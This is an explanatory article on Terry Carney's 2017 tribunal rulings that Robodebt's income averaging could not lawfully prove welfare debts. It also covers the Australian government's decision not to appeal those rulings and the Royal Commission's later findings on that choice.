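# Terry Carney's 2017 tribunal rulings against Robodebt income averaging, and the government's choice not to appeal them

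## Income averaging and the tribunal system before the first ruling, 2015 to early 2017

Robodebt is the common name for an automated scheme the Australian government used to raise debts against current and former welfare recipients from 2015 to November 2019. The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink, with what employers had told the tax office, and treated many of the gaps as overpaid benefits. It relied on income averaging, which spread a person's tax-office income evenly over fortnights and treated the result as what they had earned in each one. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed federal government decisions, ruled in five cases that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government accepted each result for the individual, appealed none of the rulings, and continued raising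 debts by the same method for another two years.

Carney is an emeritus professor at the University of Sydney who specialises in welfare law. ABC News (2023) put his service on the tribunal at almost 40 years, which includes his time on its predecessor for welfare cases. He told the Royal Commission into Robodebt that he had doubted the scheme since he first became aware of the budget papers. Catherine Holmes led that public inquiry, which reported in July 2023.

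The Department of Human Services ("the department") ran Centrelink and designed the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it.

### How a year's income became a debt

Australian agencies had matched welfare records against other agencies' data for more than 30 years, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. In 2015 the department changed how it used the mismatches it found.

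Until then, a mismatch led to an inquiry. Matthew Butt (2017), in *Administrative law and Centrelink's "robodebt" system*, described the old process, drawing on the experience of the National Social Security Rights Network, whose member services help welfare recipients with legal problems. A specialist officer read the person's file and asked about the difference. If the officer received no satisfactory explanation, they obtained detailed pay records, in many cases directly from the employer, and entered the earnings for each fortnight into a payment calculator. Officers sometimes averaged income as a fallback when a full investigation had not found the fortnightly figures, often with the recipient's agreement that the average was about right.

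Officers reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the size of the discrepancy and the likelihood of overpayment, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). A departmental email of November 2014 said that 260,000 people had a discrepancy in a single year. Officials saw the unreviewed files as money to be collected. Their proposal covered 866,857 discrepancies from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, with expected gross savings of more than $1 billion. The Royal Commission thought this reasoning was poor, because a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment and the files that officers had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money.

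Under Robodebt, the department used a computer system to compare the pay and employment dates an employer had reported to the tax office with the person's own reports. If they differed, the department sent the person a letter asking them to go online within 21 days and confirm or correct the tax-office figure. If the person confirmed the figure or did not respond, the system divided the pay evenly over the fortnights of the declared employment, which employers often gave as the whole financial year. The system then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight using the averaged income and recorded the difference as a debt, often adding a 10 per cent "recovery fee". The department collected the debt by docking current benefits, sending in debt collectors or taking tax refunds.

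A simplified example shows the fault. A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then stops work, claims a benefit and earns nothing for the remaining 13. The employer reports $13,000 to the tax office and gives the whole year as the period of employment, so the system averages the income to $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150 a fortnight. The student truthfully reports no income while on the benefit and receives the full amount. Because the averaged income is $350 over the threshold, the system calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, a student who owes nothing is charged with a debt of $2,275, plus a fee of $227.50.

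Other work histories can produce the same $13,000. Suppose a student earned $500 every fortnight from one job all year, claimed the benefit for the second half and reported no earnings. That student received $2,275 too much, and averaging gives the correct debt because every fortnight equals the average. A student who earned $1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit, concealed it, and left both the job and the benefit at midyear would owe $5,525 (if the benefit was large enough to fall by that much), but averaging would again produce $2,275. The annual total is the same in all of these cases, so it cannot show which one occurred. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, identifies the mathematical error as the assumption that an average is a reliable guide to the fortnights that make it up.

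Real cases followed the pattern of the first student. Butt gave the example of "Max", who lost his job in late 2010, claimed unemployment benefit and reported the small amounts of casual work he found. Years later he confirmed the tax-office figure of about $18,000 because it matched his payment summary. The system spread the money over the whole year and gave him a debt and a penalty. After he found proof of when he had lost the job, a Centrelink officer cut the debt to zero. Deanna Amato, whose case later reached the Federal Court, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student payment for the second. Students were especially exposed because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year starts near the beginning of the calendar year.

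Few of the people the scheme targeted had a steady income. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy researcher, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and summarised the results on the blog Austaxpolicy in 2023. Among recipients with any income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income across a financial year. The share was around 5 per cent for the main unemployment benefit and for the student payment Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. More than 80 per cent of people with variable incomes had periods when their income was over $200 a fortnight above or below their own average.

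Butt did not regard the wrong debts as a computer fault. The automated system needed a rule for people who sent in no fortnightly details, and the department chose averaging, although Centrelink's own guidelines recognised the risk of error. That choice affected most people in the scheme. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, and some of those merely confirmed the annual figure, as Max had. The department put the system fully online in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

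The fee was a separate legal problem, because the Social Security Act 1991 reserved it for people who had failed without reasonable excuse to give information about their income, or who had knowingly or recklessly given false information. Previously, an officer would have tried to speak to the person before deciding whether to add the fee. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered on what grounds a computer could add it automatically.

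### The legal advice of 2014

Officials at the Department of Social Services recognised that income averaging conflicted with the law before the scheme existed. The 1991 Act ties the benefit to income in each fortnight, so that people have support when they need it. When the Department of Human Services proposed the idea in late 2014, staff at Social Services asked colleagues for an opinion. A policy official replied on 7 November that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that debts calculated by it could be wrong in law. The official could not see how anyone would defend such debts in a tribunal or court, particularly when Human Services could ask employers for the real figures, and added that Social Services could not let them "reach a tribunal".

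On 18 December 2014, a Social Services lawyer gave very short formal advice that a debt from averaged income "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Some later accounts are less cautious. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech he gave as president of the tribunal, said the lawyers had called averaging inconsistent with the legislation. People inside Social Services also took the advice in that stronger sense. In January 2015, a manager told a deputy secretary that the department's lawyers had confirmed that averaging did not accord with the law.

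In a June 2014 minute, the department's compliance managers cited a provision of the Act that they believed allowed averaging, and named departmental policy as the obstacle. They never had that reading properly tested. The department's lawyers advised on the new process in January 2015 but did not address whether averaging was lawful, because the request had not raised it. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, reported that the department consulted lawyers three times in 2015 and never explicitly asked them whether averaging was lawful. Holmes observed that Social Services had legal advice on the matter and had not handed it over.

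The department knew of Social Services' objection, and for a time ministers did too. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, and Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison agreed on 20 February that the two departments should work on that change. By 3 March officials had drafted a budget proposal stating that no legislation was necessary. They did not mention averaging, and they wrote that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission called that statement false. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015, and the scheme went ahead without an amendment to the Act.

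A decade later, there was still dispute about how the objection disappeared in those few weeks. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Mark Withnell, a senior manager in the department, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. The Royal Commission had pointed to a practical reason for avoiding Parliament, which was that an amendment would have had to change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and would certainly have met opposition.

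By early 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had opened an inquiry. Social Services then obtained a second in-house opinion. Its lawyer wrote that the government could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given the chance to supply details and had not done so. The lawyer cited no statute or court decision, and the Royal Commission later found that the opinion was wrong and that pressure on its author had influenced it. Recipients disputing debts at the time could not use these internal papers. Even a well-informed critic such as Butt, writing in March 2017, called the legality of averaging a complex question. He noted that the Act expressly allowed it only for pensions such as the age pension, and only for income that did not relate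 to a particular period of work.

### From internal review to the Federal Court

A person who disputed a debt first went through an internal Centrelink review, in which an authorised review officer reconsidered the decision and gave reasons. Many disputes ended there or earlier, because Centrelink would also recalculate a debt when someone produced new payslips. People had to suspect that something was wrong before they could object, and the debt notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated.

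The next step was the first tier of the tribunal, its Social Services and Child Support Division. The tribunal conducted merits review, which meant it considered the facts and law of a decision afresh, whereas a court checks only whether a decision is lawful. Kyrou describes first-tier hearings as private and inquisitorial, with the tribunal member leading the questioning and the applicant the only party present. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, partly to protect applicants' privacy.

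Either side could then take the case to the second tier, the tribunal's General Division, without needing permission. The division conducted another full merits review, but an adversarial one in which both the recipient and the government had to appear, and it usually published its decision. Either side could appeal that decision to the Federal Court, but only on questions of law. The court sits in public, and its rulings on the law, unlike the tribunal's, bind government agencies in later cases.

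Recipients and the government both had the right to a second review, but that right worked unevenly when the dispute was about the averaging method itself. A recipient who won at the first tier had no debt left to contest, and so no reason to go further. If a first-tier member ruled in private that averaging was unlawful, only the government could take the case to the second tier, where the decision would be published, and from there to the Federal Court.

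Butt anticipated part of this difficulty. He argued that if Centrelink and the tribunal corrected individual debts well enough, the courts might never examine the method, because no case raising the legal question would reach them. A recipient could in principle skip the tribunal and ask a federal court to review the original decision, but the court might decline to hear the case because merits review was available. Butt published this argument on 8 March 2017. Carney handed down his first Robodebt ruling the same month, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

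## Carney's five rulings, March to September 2017

Carney gave his first Robodebt ruling on 8 March 2017, the same day Butt published his article. Bill Shorten, the government services minister, gave parliament that date when he summarised the inquiry's findings (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Kyrou, who also drew on the inquiry's report, places the ruling in March. ABC News dated the five rulings from April to September, which is too late for the first.

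### The first case

The first case concerned a debt that the department had calculated by averaging pay data from the tax office. In *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, a law journal article he published after leaving the tribunal, Carney (2018) accepted that any mismatch between such data and a person's own reports justified an inquiry, and that it made sense to ask the person for records first. He and Centrelink disagreed about what should happen when the person had none. Many Robodebt debts went back to 2010, but until late 2016 Centrelink's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had since closed. Centrelink still had legal powers to demand pay records from employers and statements from banks, but under Robodebt it had stopped using them to obtain wage records.

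Before deciding the case, Carney asked the department to explain its legal position. Section 39AA(5) of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act 1975 allowed him to require submissions on particular questions of law. He also invited the department to take part in the hearing, but it declined, and the first tier had no power to compel it to attend. According to Kyrou, the department's written submissions left two of Carney's questions unanswered and did not consider whether income averaging was lawful.

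Carney told the Royal Commission that it was unprecedented for the department not to engage on a point of law. In his 2018 article, he described a wider pattern at the first tier, where Centrelink did not mention the legal basis for the debts it was defending and was "elliptical at best" when a member directed it to make submissions. Shorten told parliament that in more than 500 tribunal cases, the government's lawyers had never cited a law supporting averaging. He was attacking his political opponents, but his account is consistent with Carney's.

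As a result, Carney decided the case without hearing a developed argument for the other side. He set aside the department's decision. Kyrou summarises the ruling as finding that averaged employer data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt, and that the method itself was therefore unlawful. The Federal Court accepted much the same view in 2019.

### Why an average did not prove a debt

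ABC News reported that Carney ruled against averaging because it lacked "sufficient strength of evidence" and "simple mathematics". The 2018 article repeats both points and sets out in full the statutory provisions and court decisions that supported them. Carney wrote a shorter version for a public-law blog in April 2018.

Carney's reasoning began with the definition of a debt. Under section 1222A of the Social Security Act 1991, a person owed a welfare debt only if a specific provision created one. The relevant provision was section 1223, which covered the difference between what a person received and what they were entitled to. No section made a mismatch with tax records a debt in itself, so Centrelink had to establish what the person had been entitled to.

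Carney reasoned that a separate law on data-matching did not fill the gap, because it left the ordinary rules about debts in place. That law allowed Centrelink to use matched data to "take action" to recover an overpayment after giving the person written notice and 28 days to respond. The only new debt it created was for an overpayment made during the notice period.

The Act based entitlement to working-age benefits on each fortnight's income before tax. It also let people build up credits that offset some of their later earnings, so their benefit could depend on the order in which they received income as well as the total. The Act had no provision for replacing actual income with a notional average.

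An average can serve as evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight only if their pay never varied. In the blog version of *Robo-Debt Illegality*, Carney (2018) compared the method to working out one fortnight's rainfall by dividing the annual total by 26. For someone with irregular work, he argued, the true debt could be almost any amount from zero up to the sum Centrelink claimed. He cited five cases from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report in which recalculation changed the debt. Two debts, of $3,777.43 and $5,874.53, fell to zero, and the other three fell by between 79 and 85 per cent. These cases show that the errors could be large, but not how common they were.

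Centrelink replied that the recipient had not disproved the figure. Carney answered by relying on *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security*, a 1984 decision in which the Full Federal Court held that neither side in a welfare case bears a formal burden of proof. The decision-maker must instead be satisfied of the facts that the legislation specifies. Justice Woodward gave the example of a tribunal deciding whether to cancel a pension because circumstances have changed. If the evidence leaves the tribunal unable to decide, it has not been satisfied that the pension should stop. But if it is deciding whether the person should ever have received the pension, the same uncertainty counts against the person.

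To raise a debt, the decision-maker must be satisfied that an overpayment occurred and know how large it was. Carney reasoned that if the evidence leaves either uncertain, there is no debt. Lawyers call this a "practical onus" on the agency, because the agency loses if nobody can establish the facts. In his blog version, Carney said more bluntly that Centrelink bore the onus.

Centrelink could have used another passage in *McDonald*, where Woodward said a tribunal might draw an unfavourable inference when someone fails to produce evidence about facts they are especially likely to know. People usually know more about their own earnings than a government agency does. But the inference is weak if the pay is up to seven years old, the agency advised people to keep payslips for six months, and the agency can ask the employer. Even if Centrelink reasonably suspected that someone had under-reported,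 it still would not know how much they earned in each fortnight.

Carney then asked how strong the evidence had to be. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 divorce case, Australia's High Court held that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, requires better evidence when the allegation is more serious. Justice Dixon warned against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". Carney considered an alleged debt serious enough for this principle to apply, since it could damage a person's standing and people seeking admission to a profession might have to disclose it. Centrelink maintained that privacy rules stopped debt collectors from using its information for other purposes, such as credit ratings, but Carney replied that the stigma of the debt remained. In his view, averaging was an indirect inference that some debt existed and an inexact proof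 of its size.

An average that gives no information about a particular fortnight also fails the ordinary standard of proof, so the argument does not depend entirely on *Briginshaw*. The principle matters more in borderline cases, such as a person with one fairly regular job, where an average would be some evidence but not very precise.

Some Centrelink decisions implied that recipients had accepted averaging. Carney cited a 1991 Federal Court decision for the rule that a decision-maker who relies on a concession instead of making the necessary findings of fact commits an error of law. On that view, when someone like Butt's client Max merely confirmed his annual income online, Centrelink still had to find out what he had earned each fortnight.

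### What the rulings could do

A person could still owe money even if the tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. In the 2018 article, Carney considered what a first-tier member should do in such a case. The member could set the decision aside and declare that there was no debt, but Centrelink could then lawfully investigate again and raise a new one, which he thought would seem odd to people who had been told they had won. The member could also adjourn and seek the pay records, either directly or by ordering Centrelink to get them, but this would be slow, and the first tier often lacked the employers' contact details. Carney preferred to set the decision aside and send it back to Centrelink, with a direction to calculate any overpayment from precise earnings in the relevant fortnights.

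Carney ruled against averaging in four more cases that year, the last of them in September. Each ruling settled only one person's case, and other tribunal members could decide an identical case differently. The rulings had some wider effect, because the head of the department had a legal duty to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions when administering welfare law. But that duty did not require the department head to follow them, and since the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, other recipients could not find Carney's reasoning and use it themselves.

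Carney was neither the first nor the only member to reject averaging. Kyrou, citing the Royal Commission, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned it as a basis for establishing income or a debt. Some members held, as Carney did, that debts based on averaging were unlawful. Others were simply not satisfied that the department's calculations were accurate, which left open the possibility that averaging might be acceptable on better facts. According to Shorten, in *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, Carney compiled a list of 210 decisions over three years, all of which favoured the applicant and five of which were his own.

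In about 114 other decisions over the same period, members accepted that averaging was appropriate in the circumstances, roughly one in five of the 545 decisions in the two groups. Some of these outcomes may have been right on their facts. Carney acknowledged an exception for people whose pay never changed, but he thought it rare because most of the debts involved half a dozen or more jobs. Kyrou describes averaging as unlawful except as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

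The Canberra Times reported the Royal Commission's finding that the tribunal members who made the 114 contrary decisions, unlike Carney, had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that bore on whether averaging was lawful. The decisions therefore show that members reached different results, but their number matters less because they do not contain a competing interpretation of the Act.

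The way first-tier hearings worked may help explain the omission. Applicants usually had little idea how Centrelink should calculate a debt, and no one from the department attended to defend the method, so the law might not come up unless the tribunal member raised it. Members were also busy, with Carney reporting that appeals to the division had risen by 44 per cent in five years while its membership had shrunk by about a third. Debt cases alone rose from 3,387 to 4,354 in 2016–17, the first full year of the online system.

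### The end of Carney's appointment

In September 2017, the month of his fifth ruling, Carney learned by email that the government would not renew his appointment. The Royal Commission heard that Cabinet had rejected the renewal, and Carney testified that the decision "came as a surprise".

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Document library* (2023) lists a draft media release, dated 11 September 2017, announcing tribunal appointments "incl. Prof Carney's". The description suggests that officials had prepared to announce another term for him, but it does not indicate why Cabinet decided against it.

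Shorten hinted at a connection in parliament in 2023. He said the previous government had done nothing about 210 adverse decisions, then added that Carney's position had not been renewed. He said he would not give a concluded view. Crikey, an Australian news site, described Robodebt as part of what it called the Coalition government's "all-out assault on the independence" of the tribunal.

The Royal Commission heard that Carney and several public servants lost their jobs or were moved after raising concerns about Robodebt. Holmes, the commissioner, found not enough evidence to infer that these changes "were part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the Scheme".

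The timing suggests a link, but establishing one would require evidence that the ministers who rejected Carney knew about his rulings and acted because of them. The rulings were private, and the Royal Commission found that even the head of the department had not been told about the adverse tribunal decisions. Ministers could have heard of them another way, but no published finding establishes that they did.

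Carney later told The Canberra Times that he was "actually pleased" to have lost the position. He said that if the government had reappointed him, he would probably have stayed until March or April 2018, then resigned to criticise the scheme in public.

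## Why the rulings were not appealed, 2017 to 2019, and what the Royal Commission found

After Carney's first ruling, the department had to recalculate one person's debt and decide whether to take the case to the tribunal's second tier. Officials called this an appeal, although it meant a new hearing of the whole case.

A departmental lawyer wrote a standard document, an Advice on Further Administrative Review, on whether to appeal. The lawyer concluded that no error of law affected the ruling and that there were no grounds for appeal, and a colleague agreed. This account comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The lawyers may have had few arguments to make on appeal, because their department's own analysis in January 2017, two months before the ruling, had found no convincing argument in favour of averaging.

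Carney had sent the debt back to the department and directed staff to recalculate it without averaging, using fortnightly salary records, which the department had statutory powers to obtain. The Royal Commission considered the direction not to use averaging clear and unqualified.

Brian Sparkes, a lawyer in the department, gave staff different advice. According to InDaily's *Robodebt* (2023), the Royal Commission heard that he told them to keep using the scheme despite the tribunal's finding that the debts were not legally enforceable. When they asked whether to write off a debt, he replied that "it is not the case we cannot raise a debt", provided they had first tried other ways to establish the person's income. This contradicted Carney's directions, which did not allow averaging as a fallback, if the staff were asking about the debt in his case. If they were asking about other people's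 debts, Sparkes was treating the ruling as applying to only one person. The Royal Commission concluded that the department carried out the rulings against it only as far as was convenient.

Staff had noticed the rulings accumulating. The exhibits published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme include an email with the subject line "A third 'Set Aside' OCI case at AAT1 Level (now there's a fourth!)". OCI stood for Online Compliance Intervention, the department's name for the online version of Robodebt, and AAT1 was the tribunal's first tier.

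Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, sent summaries of these cases to the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, on 19 April 2017. She sent Musolino an update on 18 May, about ten weeks after Carney's March ruling, which included that ruling with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. Musolino accepted at the inquiry that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues that tribunal decisions raised.

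### Elizabeth Bundy's evidence

Bundy testified in January 2023 that she had never read Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her as saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. But Carney's ruling was in the summaries she had sent to Musolino. The Royal Commission inferred that the ruling's significance was obvious to her, and thought she should have read it and, if necessary, obtained legal advice. It attributed her failure to a departmental culture that did not allow officers to reflect critically on challenges to the scheme.

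She had not read the 2014 legal advice on averaging either. She said it had been an extremely busy time and that she had "made the assumption these things had been resolved".

When Bundy spoke of "a flawed assumption", she was referring to the department's evidence, not its reasons for not appealing. Officials believed they could rely on tax-office data when they could not contact an employer, according to The New Daily's *Senior official admits 'flawed assumptions' underpinned robodebt* (2023). Angus Scott, a barrister who questioned witnesses for the inquiry, put it to her that no evidence had supported the department's decisions, and she conceded that "in hindsight" the assumption was flawed.

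Bundy agreed that if the department disagreed with the adverse rulings, it would have had to challenge them. She also accepted that leaving Carney's March ruling unchallenged amounted to an admission that it was correct.

The inquiry saw an email in which one of her colleagues worried that the department might not appeal a decision reducing a debt to zero. "If they don't it will open up Pandora's box," the colleague wrote. The colleague presumably feared that an unchallenged ruling would help other people dispute debts calculated in the same way. The email is evidence that someone close to the appeals process understood the wider stakes. It does not support the idea that the department avoided second-tier appeals to prevent such disputes, because the colleague thought an appeal would prevent them.

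### The advice of May 2018

Renée Leon became head of the department in September 2017. On 26 February 2018, Musolino emailed her about one of Carney's rulings and mentioned that it contained criticism of the online system. Leon replied on 1 March, requesting a copy and asking, "Did we make an error?" Musolino sent the ruling five days later and advised that the department had made no error, because it had based its decision on the information it had at the time.

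Leon told the inquiry that she raised the matter again around the start of April, in one of her monthly meetings with Musolino, and asked more than once whether they were confident that the program was lawful. According to Leon, Musolino said they were, and explained that a decision-maker could rely on the best available evidence. The Royal Commission observed that this expression has no particular legal status, since the best evidence available must still be capable of supporting the decision. The same point had been central to Carney's reasoning.

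The Royal Commission considered it reasonable for Leon, who was new to the job, to rely on her chief counsel's advice about the ruling. It found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for presenting the department's legal position as strong. It also noted that Musolino was in a difficult position, because giving the right advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why she had not given it in 2017.

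On 4 May 2018, after Carney had left the tribunal, another first-tier decision went against the department. This time, the lawyer who advised on a challenge considered how an appeal would affect the scheme. Kyrou quotes the advice, which recommended against a challenge because it would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena" and create "a risk that the whole approach" would be undermined. The Department of Social Services then discontinued an appeal in the case, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The government had evidently begun a challenge, but it never pursued one to a decision.

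The May 2018 advice shows that, in one case, at least one government lawyer wanted to avoid a second-tier hearing because it would expose the legal problem to the public and might end the scheme. An appeal in 2017 would have carried the same risk of exposure, so the same motive is plausible, but the advice does not establish why the department did not appeal Carney's five rulings that year. The lawyers who reviewed his first ruling gave a different reason, that it contained no error of law. They could have believed this, applied the wrong test, or preferred not to mention the publicity.

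A month earlier, in an April 2018 blog article, Carney had written of "what appears to be a deliberate policy by Centrelink not to appeal". He inferred this from the absence of appeals, without access to the internal advice. The May document supports his inference for one case, but proving a standing policy would require evidence of an instruction or understanding that covered the others.

### Testing the department's reasons

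The department's lawyers relied mainly on the absence of an error of law. An appeal to the Federal Court required such an error, but a second-tier hearing started afresh and did not depend on any mistake by the first-tier member. The department could have asked for a second-tier hearing because it wanted a different result, and used it to present the legal argument it had not given Carney.

An agency may reasonably choose not to appeal a decision it thinks is correct. But Carney's conclusion was about the method, not just one person's records. If he had made no legal error, the department had no basis for the debts it was raising against other people from the same kind of data alone.

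The defence is stronger for adverse decisions in which a member was only not satisfied with the figures in one case. An agency can accept such a finding without abandoning its method, but this becomes harder when members keep rejecting the figures for the same reason.

The department also justified continuing with averaging by pointing to disagreement among tribunal members, some of whom had accepted the method. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the adverse decisions on this ground, The Canberra Times reported. The department was right that one first-tier ruling did not bind other members, but their disagreement about the law was a good reason to seek an authoritative answer. It could have done so at the second tier and then, if necessary, in the Federal Court. Because the department did not appeal, the disagreement remained unresolved.

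The Royal Commission considered a third possible explanation, that officials wanted to spare welfare recipients the strain of another hearing. That strain is real, particularly for someone who has just won. Holmes thought that "one is entitled to be cynical" about this explanation, and noted that the concern did not seem to have been foremost in the mind of the lawyer who wrote the May 2018 advice. Even if the concern was genuine, the government's litigation principles required officials to weigh it against wider interests. The department appears to have disregarded the fact that the legality of a whole program was at stake. It would have needed to contest only one suitable case to test that legality.

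Carney testified that it was unusual for the department not to appeal. In his long experience on the tribunal, it "rapidly appealed" decisions that threatened a major government policy, The New Daily reported. Robodebt was a major policy, but his account is one member's recollection rather than a count of cases.

A recipient brought the Robodebt case that did reach a second-tier decision, *Gosse* (2018), which an article on Austaxpolicy describes. Centrelink had already accepted a first-tier ruling that it must obtain the actual fortnightly figures, which removed its main reason to defend averaging in that case. The recipient thought those figures were still too high.

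### How the rulings stayed private

The rulings were secret in the first place because the tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions. The Royal Commission saw no obvious reason why the tribunal could not have published the significant ones with applicants' names removed. In his 2018 blog article, Carney had partly blamed the tribunal's leadership for not doing this. Publication would have helped members decide similar cases consistently and shown the public how they were applying the law.

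The department then took advantage of a practice it had not created, and did not mention the adverse rulings to applicants or tribunal members in later cases. Australian government agencies have a model litigant obligation to act fairly and consistently in legal disputes. In tribunal cases, they must also use their best endeavours to help the tribunal reach its decision. The Royal Commission rejected the Commonwealth's submission that staying silent about the rulings did not breach the model litigant obligation.

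The Royal Commission's reasoning covered both the rulings and the decision not to challenge them. A tribunal member who knew that the department had let several similar rulings stand would have had a strong indication of its confidence in averaging, but members generally could not find this out for themselves. By staying silent, the department withheld relevant information from them and made inconsistent decisions more likely. It also gained an advantage over recipients, who could not cite reasoning that the department's own lawyers probably considered correct.

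The rulings also did not reach the bodies that might have acted on them. The department was supposed to report significant legal issues to the Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees agencies' legal work, but it reported none of the Robodebt decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman seems not to have known about them. The Ombudsman's office sent out its draft report on Robodebt on 10 March 2017, two days after Carney's first ruling, and published the final version in April. An appendix contained a letter from the head of Social Services giving an assurance that the scheme complied with the legislation. Both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

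Section 8(f) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 required the Secretary, the department's most senior public servant, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the Secretary about the adverse rulings, so the Secretary could not meet this obligation. Kyrou's account of the finding treats the two departments as one for convenience. The Secretary was almost certainly the head of Social Services, since that department administered the Act and the Commission directed to it a recommendation for a system to bring significant decisions to the secretary's attention.

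The finding does not cover Human Services, whose head, Leon, received one of Carney's rulings in March 2018. It also does not mean that the head of Social Services knew of no legal objection. Kathryn Campbell, who moved to that post in September 2017, was still running Human Services in July 2017 when she received a summary of a conference paper in which the barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legal basis. The Royal Commission found that she showed an apparent lack of interest in his arguments.

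The two departments had a joint procedure for handling tribunal decisions, the Standing Operational Statements, but it was largely for managing cases one at a time. The Royal Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing the decisions together, monitoring the legal principles in them or raising important ones with senior officers. This suggests that poor administration explains at least some of the silence. It does not explain the May 2018 advice, whose author saw the wider significance of a ruling and recommended against a challenge for that reason.

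### How many rulings there were

The number of adverse decisions depends on the period and on what counts as adverse. The Royal Commission counted 431 from 2016 to 2022, including every first-tier decision in which the member was not satisfied with the department's calculation because it used averaging.

Carney's list of 210 decisions, which Shorten cited in parliament, covered three years and consisted of decisions in favour of applicants. The Royal Commission examined a longer period and classified decisions by how the tribunal member dealt with averaging, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Adding them together could count some decisions twice.

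Neither figure shows how many warnings the department had received by a particular date. The count of 431 extends more than two years past November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income, so officials did not have all those decisions while the scheme was running. In April and May 2017, they were still counting a third and a fourth decision in their emails, if the subject line dates from the same period as Bundy's summaries. The reasoning in the decisions mattered more to the legal question than their number, and Carney's March ruling alone gave the department grounds to seek a second-tier hearing or stop using the method.

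### The documents released in 2026

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter. The 56-page chapter became public in 2026, three years after the main report, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). Also in 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its investigation of the six people referred to it. The investigation covered only the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet proposal, officials' dealings with the Ombudsman and a consulting firm in 2017, and Leon's questions to Musolino about legality in 2018. It did not set out to investigate the department's failure to appeal.

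One of Carney's tribunal rulings had prompted Leon's questions. The anti-corruption commission concluded that Musolino had not engaged in corrupt conduct as its Act defines it. That conclusion does not establish whether her advice was sound.

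## Carney's published critique, the court cases and the reforms, 2018 to 2026

Carney began publishing criticism of Robodebt in March 2018, six months after his last ruling. In his journal article, and the blog version that followed in April, he repeated the argument about proof from his rulings. He also asked why Australia's legal institutions had failed to stop the scheme in nearly two years, a question he could not address as a tribunal member deciding one person's case.

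### How an agency could keep losing and carry on

Carney's answer centred on "administrative non-acquiescence", a term that lawyers in the United States had used in the 1980s in disputes over the Social Security Administration. An agency does this when it obeys a ruling for the person who won but keeps the policy that the ruling rejected. He wrote that this "rewards the resourceful few at the expense of the vulnerable many". People with the stamina for internal review and a tribunal hearing generally got rid of the debt, while many others assumed that Centrelink knew what it was doing and tried to pay.

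Centrelink maintained in public that the debts had a legal basis, but Carney complained that it had never explained its reasoning to the tribunal, the Ombudsman or Parliament. Because Centrelink lost in private and did not appeal, outsiders could not test its position. He thought undisclosed settlements could hide a dispute in the same way. In *Australian Social Services Scandals*, the text of a lecture he gave in December 2025, Carney (2026) added early Federal Court test cases to the avenues he believes the government gamed.

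Carney contrasted Robodebt with *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case about the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefit to school leavers over the summer break. The High Court ruled against the government within months, without help from the system of tribunals and complaint bodies that Australians later admired.

Carney criticised the bodies that had examined Robodebt and missed the legal problem. He thought the Ombudsman's 2017 report impressive on administration, but called its failure to press the question of legality an "unforgivable mistake". According to Carney's summary, the Royal Commission later found that the Ombudsman's office had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports, in a culture of "keeping in with government".

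In 2017 a Senate committee recommended that the department resume full responsibility for verifying debts from actual fortnightly earnings. Carney replied that the law already required this. The committee had proposed it as a reform because its witnesses knew general legal principles but not the details of social security law.

Carney also blamed his own tribunal's leaders for the lack of published rulings, and suggested that they start by publishing those in cases an agency had lost and chosen not to appeal.

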